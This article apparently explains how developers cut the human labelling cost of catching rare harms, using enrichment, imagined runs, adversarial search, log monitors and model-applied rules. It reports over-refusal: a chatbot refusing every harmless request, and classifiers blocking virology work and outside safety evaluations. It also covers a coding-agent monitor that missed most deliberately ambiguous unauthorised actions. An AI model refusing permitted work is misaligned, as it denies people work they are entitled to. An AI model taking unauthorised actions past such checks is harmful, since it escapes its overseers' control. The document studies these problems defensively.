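*Asking Smarter Questions* starts with demonstrations, then uses ranking questions to resolve what they leave unclear. It assumes that a few questions take less effort than further demonstrations, and its participants rated the questions as less work overall. Ghosal and colleagues argue against using this order for everyone. Someone who struggles with the controls might do better answering questions from the start, while a skilled driver might do better to keep demonstrating.

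### Ten thousand answers of each kind

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six forms of feedback on a larger scale, using simulated answers in ten environments that included walking robots and motorway driving. Four of the forms were ratings from 1 to 10, rankings, corrections and demonstrations. The other two were descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions, and rankings of such groups. Each form had 10,000 items.

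The two kinds of description usually did best, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added errors to the answers, descriptions were little affected, whereas the rewards learned from ratings and rankings drifted further from the true reward. Small errors sometimes improved the behaviour of agents trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors kept the model from overfitting to pairs of runs that were almost equally good.

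Descriptions may be less attractive when they come from real people. A program can easily average the reward over a group of similar body positions, but a person would need a way to see what the positions have in common. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be hard. An instruction such as "Stay well away from anything fragile" also covers a group of situations, and it is much easier for a person to give than separate scores for 10,000 groups.

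The researchers combined all six forms by averaging the scores from their separate reward models. The combination matched the best single form for one running robot but did no better than the average form for a walking one. In preliminary tests on an earlier version of the running task, every pair of forms without corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections were the weakest form, and mixtures that included them did worse.

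This seems to contradict the experiments with side effects, in which corrections did best. The difference probably comes from how the learners used each correction. The agents that learned about rugs and puddles turned one correction into a label for every available action, but the running robot's reward model got only one comparison from each correction, between the original movement and an expert's. The running robot also had to learn how to move well, while the other agents already knew their task and only needed to learn what to avoid.

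Collecting the same number of answers also takes much more work for some forms of feedback than for others. If a rating took five seconds, 10,000 of them would take about 14 hours. If a demonstration took a minute, 10,000 would take about 167 hours. In the time needed for 10,000 ratings, a developer could collect only about 830 demonstrations, and an experiment that uses 10,000 items of each form doesn't show how well an agent would learn from 830.

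### How much effort each form takes

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons measured the effort of 144 real people who answered in four forms, half while teaching a program to land a spacecraft in a simple game and half while captioning photos. The last two columns give the order of preference in each task.

| Form | Spacecraft | Photos | Spacecraft | Photos |
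|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration ("showing") | Land it with the keyboard | Type a caption | 1st | 3rd |
| Approval ("categorising") | Thumbs up or down for one video | Thumbs up or down for one caption | 3rd | 1st |
| Ranking ("sorting") | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions | 2nd | 2nd |
| Marking ("evaluating") | Select the best part of a video | Select the parts of the photo that justify a caption | 4th | 4th |

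Marking took longest in both tasks, and participants found it the hardest and most frustrating form. Rankings of landings took longer than demonstrations or approvals, understandably, since each ranking involved two videos. In both tasks, people were more confident in their demonstrations and approvals than in their rankings. Koppol and colleagues didn't use the answers to train anything, so it is unclear whether the more confident answers were also more useful.

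It is surprising that marking did so poorly, since marking passages in chatbot answers added only 36 seconds to the time a ranking took. But Koppol's participants had to find the single best stretch of a run, which may be difficult if most of it is equally good. Marking a harm is different, because someone who has just seen a vase fall can probably point to the moment at once.

Measures of effort can also conflict. Koppol and colleagues asked people to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, assuming that slower reactions meant more mental effort. Participants reacted fastest while marking photos, although they rated that as the hardest form of feedback. They also spent the longest on it, so they may have had more time to watch the circle.

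Demonstrations were the favourite form of feedback when people landed a spacecraft with a keyboard, because that was easy, but they were the most work when people had to push a robot arm around. A table of the effort each form takes on one task may therefore be badly wrong for another. Coroiu and colleagues note that yes-or-no ratings are quick to give but a robot needs more of them. The developer has to measure both the time per answer and the number of answers needed on the same task.

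### From queries to minutes

Suppose a developer wants to bring the harm a robot does down to a fixed level. Strict approval needs 500 queries, about the number at which Saisubramanian and colleagues saw a large reduction. The other numbers here are invented. Corrections need 100 queries. An approval takes 10 seconds, and a correction takes 20 seconds plus the time spent watching for a mistake. Because the robot improves, that watching time rises from an average of 20 seconds for the first 50 corrections to 120 seconds for the last 50.

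The developer could also switch from corrections to approvals halfway. If one correction teaches as much as five approvals throughout, 250 approvals can replace the last 50 corrections.

| Plan | Queries | Labeller's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 corrections | 100 | 150 min |
| 50 corrections, then 250 approvals | 300 | 75 min |
| 500 approvals | 500 | 83 min |

Using only corrections takes the fewest queries but the most time. Using only approvals takes the most queries, and slightly more time than mixing the two. A correction saves time here only if it takes less than 50 seconds, which is five times as long as an approval. The first 50 corrections take 40 seconds each and the rest take 140 seconds each, so it saves time to switch to approvals after the first 50.

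The mixture's 8-minute lead would disappear if each of the last corrections were worth six approvals instead of five, and the experiments on order give good reason to doubt that this ratio stays the same after switching forms. The developer could check by timing a few answers in each form and retraining the robot after every 50 or so answers.

The ranking changes again if someone has to supervise the robot anyway, because the 100 corrections then take only 33 minutes of extra work.

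## Finding rare harms for people to label

When a harm is rare, labellers spend nearly all their time on safe behaviour. Raising the harm rate can therefore save far more time than speeding up each answer. The table compares these two approaches for the careful Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues, using the same human-time formula and 120 examples as before.

| Change | Seconds per item | Harm rate | Labelling time | Cost at $10 an hour |
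|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,667 hours | $26,667 |
| Halve the time per label | 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,333 hours | $13,333 |
| Raise the harm rate | 0.8 | 1 in 100 | 2.7 hours | $27 |

At a harm rate of 1 in 100, even a labeller spending 20 seconds on each item would finish in 67 hours. Labellers also miss fewer harms when harms are common, as the baggage-scan experiments showed.

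Enrichment means raising the harm rate above its level in ordinary use. It has diminishing returns, because once half the items are harmful, further enrichment can at most halve the time needed to label a given number of harmful items, and the classifier needs safe examples too. The total time should also include the hours spent finding or making the harmful items.

### Starting the agent near the danger

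In a simulation, the developer can place the robot next to a vase instead of waiting for it to get there. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap*, starting some runs close to an obstacle that a sliding puck, a robot arm or a four-legged walker had to avoid. They also hid the penalty for collisions during labelling, so the agent didn't learn to avoid the obstacle and kept producing examples of collisions.

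Labelling took about 3 hours for the puck and the arm and about 5 hours for the walker. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, so 3 hours of labelling would give about 108,000 labels.

Labelling was this fast because people only had to mark contact with the obstacle, not judge whether the agent was heading for a crash. Before each action, the agent used a learned model of its own movements to predict the next several steps, and a classifier trained on the labels checked the predicted states for danger. If it found any, a planner chose a safer action. In one task the puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so blocking an action at the last moment would have been too late. Looking ahead nearly eliminated collisions in the puck tasks, while a version of Saunders and colleagues' method, which didn't look ahead, failed wherever the agent had to react early.

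Starting runs near a hazard works only if the developer already knows where the hazard is. A thousand runs that start beside a vase will produce many examples of the robot breaking the vase, but none of the robot unplugging a freezer on another floor. The developer also needs a simulator, or objects that are cheap to replace.

### Asking about runs that never happened

A program can also make up dangerous runs and ask people about them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. A neural network first learns from recorded runs to predict what happens after each action. The program then uses it to compose four kinds of imagined run:

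- Runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- Runs with the highest predicted reward, which may expose a harmful route that the reward model wrongly favours.
- Runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of harm.
- Runs unlike any that the person has already labelled.

The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model retrains, and the cycle repeats. To keep the runs believable, the program picks the run with the highest value of

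usefulness + λ × log(probability of the run)

With λ at zero, the robot might jump from the mailroom to the vase in one step, and the labeller might not understand what happened. With λ very high, the run will contain nothing unusual. A low value was essential in a small navigation task, but the highest value worked best in a car-racing game.

In the navigation task, the researchers trained the agent in the corner farthest from a trap, then tested it near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked for labels only on their own runs never learned that the trap existed, and failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this difference, so it demonstrates the problem but not how common it is. A program, rather than a person, gave all the labels.

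#### The same method with paid contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people and a three-dimensional arena. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Contractors rated each imagined clip by drawing a curve that rose when the agent did well and dropped to the bottom when it came too close to danger.

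| Work | People | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely, to train the simulator | 20 | 160 hours |
| Judging 500 random imagined clips | 1 | 8 hours |
| Judging 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 1 | 2 hours |

Rahtz and colleagues also say that each curve took about 90 seconds to judge, which would bring the judging time to 17.5 hours instead of 10. Either way, at least nine tenths of the human time went into exploring the arena. A developer who reused the simulator for several tasks could spread that exploration time across them.

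A conventional agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST cut the number of falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors caused all the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. It avoided at least 600 falls, using at most about 18 minutes of human time per fall avoided. But the ReQueST agent did worse at its task, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent collected all three.

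When the researchers removed every run with a fall from the data and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. The labellers could mark "too close to the edge" without seeing a fall. This wouldn't work for a harm without warning signs, such as a gripper opening and dropping a porcelain cup.

The simulator was also blurry, and apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view. Contractors were told to score very blurry stretches as zero, which is neutral, so a harm that the simulator drew badly would enter the data as harmless behaviour. A separate "can't tell" answer would prevent this. Better video models should reduce the blur, but a simulator can't be relied on to show a kind of accident that nothing in its data suggests.

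Imagined runs don't automatically contain many rare events either. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so a developer has to steer the imagined runs towards the events that matter.

### Paying people to look for failures

People can also search for harms. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested this on a program that continued stories. A classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries the classifier would let through, and the researchers retrained it on those examples. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with and without software that suggested changes to the text.

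| Classifier | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the failures | 20 min | 13 min |
| After training on the failures | 44 min | 26 min |

Random sampling would have been far slower. The original classifier missed only two injuries in 100,033 randomly drawn examples. If a labeller took 10 seconds per example, finding one missed injury that way would take about 139 hours, more than 400 times as long as the slower of the two searches. Searching also raised the share of examples with injuries, which was 2.4% for the random examples, 46% for those that contractors wrote by hand for training, and 62% to 84% for the sets they made with the software.

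The researchers had a language model paraphrase the hand-written examples, which cheaply turned about 1,500 into 12,500. But only 21% of the paraphrases contained an injury, so people still had to label them.

After training, contractors took twice as long to find failures, which could mean that the classifier had become safer or that they had run out of ideas. Some evidence supports each explanation. The failures they found in the retrained classifiers were somewhat milder, and many were borderline. But when the researchers searched themselves, they tried different approaches and found more blatant injuries. Search time therefore depends on the searchers' ideas as well as the classifier's safety.

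Borderline cases also make labels less reliable. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the searched examples and 0.39% of the random ones, though most of the random examples were easy because nobody got hurt in them. For training, Ziegler and colleagues treated "unsure" as an injury, which is safer than the neutral score for blurry clips.

The examples found by the search clearly protected the classifier against similar searches, but it is less clear whether they reduced failures in ordinary use. Each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the random test set. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a fairly large improvement.

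### Letting a model read the logs first

Once an agent is in use, its logs may already contain examples of the harm. A model can read all the logs and send people only the suspicious ones. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI used such a monitor on tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest-level alert.

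One person working full time would need about 14 years to read 10 million runs, even at 10 seconds each, but only about a month to review 1,000 alerts at 10 minutes each.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and found others. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out harms that both the employees and the monitor missed, and those are hard to check for. Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the safe ones. Of the roughly 5,090 runs it flags, 1.8% are harmful, which is 177 times the rate among all runs. The other ten harmful runs are among nearly 995,000 unflagged ones, and a labeller who checks 5,000 of those at random has a 95% chance of finding none of them.

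When a random sample of n items contains no harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If a sample of 5,000 runs contains none, up to about 0.06% of the unflagged logs, or nearly 600 runs, could still be harmful.

#### Choosing what would teach the most

A system can also choose the items whose labels are likely to teach it the most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) did this for rankings of chatbot answers. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and a reward model estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The two most successful selection methods picked pairs that were likely to differ widely in quality. Training on the selected pairs matched or beat training on conventionally chosen data while using as little as a sixth as many labels.

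A language model did the labelling, and the tests measured general quality, so the sixfold saving may not hold when people label rare harms. The method also depends on the reward model's estimates. If the reward model has never learned that a broken vase matters, it may predict no difference between a run that breaks the vase and one that doesn't, so that the method never selects that pair for labelling.

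### Estimating how rare a harm is

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. Recent work on language models offers several ways to estimate the rate of a behaviour without waiting for it to appear. Developers can use these estimates to decide which situations are worth having a person label.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most predictable answer to each, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times.

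Angell and colleagues estimate the rates of rare harms with fewer samples by altering the model to make harmful answers more likely, sampling from the altered version, and correcting for the change. Suppose 40 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, or 8%, and each is 800 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 8% / 800, or 1 in 10,000. If 500 answers were sampled from the original model instead, most likely none would be harmful.

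The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to get matching results. An automatic judge scored the answers, but needing fewer would matter even more if people scored them. At 30 seconds an answer, a person would take about 4 hours to score 500 answers and 83 hours to score 10,000. The estimate applies to only one wording of a request, though, and harmless-looking changes to the wording sometimes shifted the rate by several orders of magnitude.

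In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address how the chance of a harm varies between prompts. They estimate the chance p that each test prompt produces the harm, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate from them to larger numbers of prompts. The forecast relies on −ln p for the worst prompt shrinking by a constant factor, for example halving, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

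| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst one | Chance of harm from that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

If one prompt in a hundred thousand causes harm about every seventh time, trying a thousand prompts once each would probably reveal nothing. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their tests on misuse. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test set, and they rest on the assumption that real users send prompts of the same kind.

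Both methods need either some access to the model's workings or many repeated answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behaviour from as few as 200 evaluations, using only the model's answers. Their program moves step by step towards prompts that produce more severe behaviour and records how unlikely each step was. They tested it on excessive use of computing resources, which can be measured without human judgement. The probability also applies to prompts drawn by their procedure, so a developer can't use it to work out how often real users would see the behaviour.

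### Correcting for an enriched sample

An enriched sample exaggerates how often the harm occurs. If the developer knows how much likelier each item was to enter the sample, a weight can undo the distortion:

weight = share of such items in ordinary use / share of such items in the sample

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million deliveries, and the labeller judges 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones, both drawn at random. The simplest way to estimate how many of the million were harmful is to count each harmful delivery in the flagged sample as 10 and each one in the unflagged sample as 990.

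| Group | Deliveries | Labelled | Harms found | Each one stands for | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

The labeller found 51 harms in 2,000 deliveries, or 2.55%. The corrected estimate is 1,490 in a million, or 0.15%, which is 17 times lower.

A single delivery accounts for two thirds of that estimate. If the labeller had missed it, the estimate would be 0.05%, and a second one like it would have raised the estimate to 0.25%. The best way to divide the labels depends on their purpose. Flagged deliveries supply most of the harmful examples for training a penalty function, but the developer needs many more labels from the unflagged group to measure the harm rate accurately.

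Ziegler and colleagues faced the same problem. Their program kept drawing continuations for a story until the classifier accepted one. Stories that often led to injuries had few accepted continuations in the test set, so the researchers gave those continuations more weight, on a range from 1 to 100. They estimated that the original classifier would let through 3 injuries per 100,000 accepted continuations, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. They warned that the true rate could be substantially higher, because they had probably missed a few failures with large weights.

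#### Correcting the classifier's scores

A classifier trained on an enriched sample also overestimates the danger of ordinary items. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

real odds = classifier's odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the sample)

Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only one delivery in a thousand is. If the classifier gives a delivery a 99% chance of harm, or odds of 99 to 1, the real odds are about 99 × 0.001 = 0.099, a probability of about 9%. This assumes that the harms in the training sample resemble those in real deliveries.

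The correction doesn't change which deliveries look most dangerous, so a developer who sets a blocking threshold by testing it on ordinary runs can skip the correction. It matters when the score is used as a penalty, because an uncorrected score would make the robot take long detours to avoid tiny risks.

#### Harms that no weight can restore

Weights can be calculated only if the developer knows how the items were chosen. For runs that start near the vase, the developer can measure how often the robot passes the vase in ordinary use. If it passes the vase on 1% of deliveries and breaks it on 5% of those, it breaks the vase on 0.05% of all deliveries. When contractors search for failures, the developer usually can't tell how often ordinary use would produce the same ones. Those failures can be used to train a classifier or show that a problem exists, but not to estimate a harm rate.

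Reweighting the sample cannot correct for a harm that had no chance of being included. If the developer starts every run near a vase, asks contractors to look for breakages and tells the monitor to flag collisions, the labeller will never see the robot unplug the freezer, and the weighted estimate for that harm will be zero.

Labellers can find fairly common harms that nobody foresaw by spending some of their time on randomly chosen runs and answering an open question such as "Did anything go wrong?" But even after 1,000 of these runs without a surprise, an unforeseen harm could still occur on nearly 3 deliveries in 1,000. Records of real accidents can fill some of the gaps, and Xu and colleagues suggest using old logs in this way. If a harm has left no record, the developer depends on somebody foreseeing it, and can then write a rule about it without any example to label.

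## Writing rules that a model applies

Anyone who realizes that a delivery robot might unplug a freezer can write the rule "Don't disconnect equipment you weren't asked to touch", without needing a recording of the mistake. A language model can then apply the rule to thousands of deliveries, real or invented, while people spend their time wording the rule and checking how the model applies it.

| Step | With the freezer rule | What people spend time on |
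|---|---|---|
| Write | State what is forbidden and what is allowed, such as unplugging a vacuum cleaner to move it | Expert thinking, and agreement among those responsible |
| Apply | A model labels deliveries, or invents some that break the rule and some that don't | Almost nothing, since the cost is computing |
| Audit | Labellers judge a sample without seeing the model's labels | Ordinary labelling |
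| Revise | An expert reads the disagreements and rewrites the rule, and the model relabels everything | Expert thinking again |
| Train and test | The developer trains a classifier or an agent on the labels, and testers try to make it fail | Searching for failures |

### People judge one rule at a time

In early versions, people applied the rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow on 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A labeller saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and marked whether it did. A reward model was trained on these labels to estimate, from a conversation and a rule, the probability that the chatbot had broken the rule.

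Specific rules made labellers agree with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 when they judged whether a conversation broke any specific rule, and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations by one general rule against harmful statements.

Specific rules also seemed to make the labels more useful. The researchers compared the reward model that was given the rules with a classifier that learned only "safe" or "unsafe". Each score below is the probability of rating a random rule-breaking conversation as worse than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

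| Model | Half the training data | All the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each rule | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Learns "safe" or "unsafe" | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The model that read the rules did better with half the data than the other model did with all of it. But their training methods also differed, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. It did no better than before on several rules, including those on insults, stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had too few labels for those rules, having limited collection to protect the labellers' wellbeing. A model can label such material without putting labellers' wellbeing at risk.

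### A model takes over the labelling

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harm with a model's judgements under 16 written principles. In the first stage, a chatbot answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and then rewrote the answer. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used one of the principles to pick the less harmful answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

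The second stage produced 182,831 comparisons. A harmlessness judgement took an average of 56 seconds in *PERSONAJUDGE*, so at that rate people would have needed about 2,800 hours to make them.

People still wrote 42,496 of the prompts, supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the trained models. The testers found the new chatbot less harmful than an older one trained on human labels for harm. However, the researchers had told them to prefer answers that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless. The labellers whose judgements trained the older chatbot had no such instruction and often rewarded evasive answers.

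Too much training made the new chatbot harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases of reassurance. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If the chatbot had been trained on human labels instead, the same fix could have required thousands of new comparisons.

#### Breaking a rule into yes-or-no statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead gave a model simple statements to check, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the reward becomes

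total reward = ordinary reward + Σ weight × probability that the statement is true

A program uses invented answers, whose correct order follows from the rules, to set the weights so that the better answer in each pair scores at least 1 point higher wherever possible. Suppose the robot's ordinary reward is −2 for the lobby and −2.5 for the corridor, and the only statement is "the route passes close to something fragile". If the model gives this statement a 90% probability for the lobby and 0% for the corridor, the weight must be −1.67 or lower to reduce the lobby's score by at least 1.5 points and put the corridor ahead by at least 1.

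The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the model's instructions. On this small set, the smallest of four models judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety labels. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
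|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper's main conclusion is that rules gave the better balance between preventing harm and avoiding false refusals. But human labels prevented more harm. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, the chatbot trained on rules produced forbidden content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who can tolerate many false refusals but hardly any harm might reasonably choose human labels.

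The first chatbot trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples in which refusing was wrong. The researchers fixed this by adding such examples, using refusals from a list of about 50. Some labellers had also preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US telephone number, which is useless to people elsewhere. A developer who notices such a problem in a rule can correct it for every item at once.

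### Classifiers trained on invented examples

A model can also use a rule to write the training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes classifiers that block requests and answers about weapons. The researchers start from written lists of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and other programs translate and paraphrase them. The researchers found the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals.

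Developers can train the classifiers without waiting for a real user to ask for help with a chemical weapon. In automated tests, a chatbot with the classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safety training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test an earlier, stricter version by attacking it, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some obtained harmful information, but none found a method that worked on all ten test questions.

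*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours. It needs one fortieth of the computing that the researchers' baseline does. A check of the chatbot's internal activity, which takes little computing, screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%.

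#### When the false refusals fall on a few people

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. That rate may barely affect most users and still make the system useless for some. For example, if one request in 2,000 comes from a toxicologist, and the classifier blocks all of those requests and no others, the overall refusal rate is 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%.

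Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but that is less informative than a miss rate. The classifier also still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, because the same knowledge can be used to make weapons or medicines.

Broad rules can also hinder safety testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers refused some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned users to expect more false positives from its safeguards on AI development while it refined them.

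#### Reading the rule each time

Some models apply a written rule without further training, so a developer can change the wording and use the new version immediately. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests two such models. For 46.3% of items, the larger model gave the correct label under every policy it was given. That is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right on 48% of items if its errors were independent.

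OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that applies written rules, and recommends considering one for complex risks. Models that apply written rules are also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own internal model reads. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches. AI labels save human time, but a developer who needs a label for every output keeps paying for computing after the rule is finished.

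### Can one sentence cover a case nobody has seen?

The case for rules is strongest when harm is rare. If a harm is a tenth as common, finding the same number of examples by labelling random deliveries takes ten times as long, but writing a rule takes no longer. The rule "Don't disconnect equipment you weren't asked to touch" also covers incubators and aquarium pumps, even if its author thought only of freezers. Because the rule itself contains little information, the model relies on what it has already learned about equipment, electricity and fish, and the rule works only if the model connects those things as the rule's author would.

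#### Vague wording

The freezer rule doesn't settle whether the robot may switch off a lamp. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of uncertainty by having models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and the three-way kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording.

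Worked examples beside each rule can reduce this. The rule's writer might list the lamp as allowed at night and the freezer as never allowed. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between models to find rules that need clearer definitions or more examples, so people can focus on the unclear cases.

Detailed rules don't prevent mistakes when the user's permission is unclear. Anthropic's automatic check for its coding agent has more than twenty rules about what to block, but it still missed 17% of real unauthorised actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test built from deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the check let through 115 of the agent's 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Another Claude model judged which actions were authorised, with human verification, and the test wasn't meant to resemble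 ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

Anthropic lets the agent edit files within the user's project without having the classifier apply the rules, because users can review and undo those edits. In the ambiguous test, the miss rate was 70% for the kinds of action the classifier does judge.

#### Rules that conflict

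Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios to make principles conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A chatbot can't both follow that instruction and give the board an honest estimate.

Five OpenAI models all broke the company's rules in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The scenarios were designed to cause conflict, so the rates should be far lower for ordinary requests.

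A fixed order of priority settles many conflicts. Anthropic's classifier looks first for a rule that forbids the action, then for an exception, and then for the user's permission. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even with permission, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The robot's developer could also decide that no delivery deadline justifies unplugging a freezer.

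#### Blind spots that models share

Suppose a robot unplugs an aquarium pump during a delivery, and the labelling model doesn't connect the unplugged pump with dead fish. The model labels the delivery "safe", and the robot learns that unplugging pumps is fine. If the same model then tests the robot, the test won't show the mistake. Mu and colleagues saw this risk in their own automated tests, which used the same statements as the training, and added tests with human judges.

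Using a different model to check the labels helps only if that model makes different mistakes. As with human labellers, adding more models can't catch a harm that they all miss.

An audit set labelled by people can reveal mistakes that models share but people don't. But it must contain enough harms to measure the miss rate. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from only 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A set with many harms, however, can make false alarms look unimportant. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) turned advertisers' policies into questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?" and tested models on 1,500 videos, 55% of which were risky. If risky videos are rare in ordinary use, a model whose flags are nearly always right in that set could still raise mostly false alarms in practice.

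The developer also needs new audit items after each revision, because retesting only the old failures won't show whether the revision introduced new ones. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's check for the coding agent, Anthropic strengthened the check. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

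#### Harms that nobody foresaw

Specific rules don't cover harms that their authors never imagined. Glaese and colleagues looked for such gaps by asking people to make the chatbot break the general rule against harmful statements. At least 19 of 566 conversations, or about 3%, contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

A vague rule is useful for finding harms that the specific rules miss. Labellers agree less about it, but someone can review each finding and write specific rules for the real harms. All the new harms in Sparrow's conversations involved dangerous information or misinformation, both of which were in a list of risks published the year before. A developer could find some gaps by comparing the rules with existing lists before paying anyone to search.

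### Hours for a rule and hours for labels

Suppose one delivery in 10,000 contains a particular harm, and a classifier needs 120 harmful examples, as the Pong classifier did. A labeller takes 10 seconds per delivery and never misses a harm. Finding the examples by labelling random deliveries would then take 120 × 10,000 × 10 seconds, or about 3,333 hours.

The alternative is to write a rule and have a model use it to label 100,000 real and invented deliveries. Two people audit 500 of the labels, spending 30 seconds on each, and audit 500 new ones after the rule is revised.

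| Work on the rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| Write the rule, its exceptions and worked examples | 8 h |
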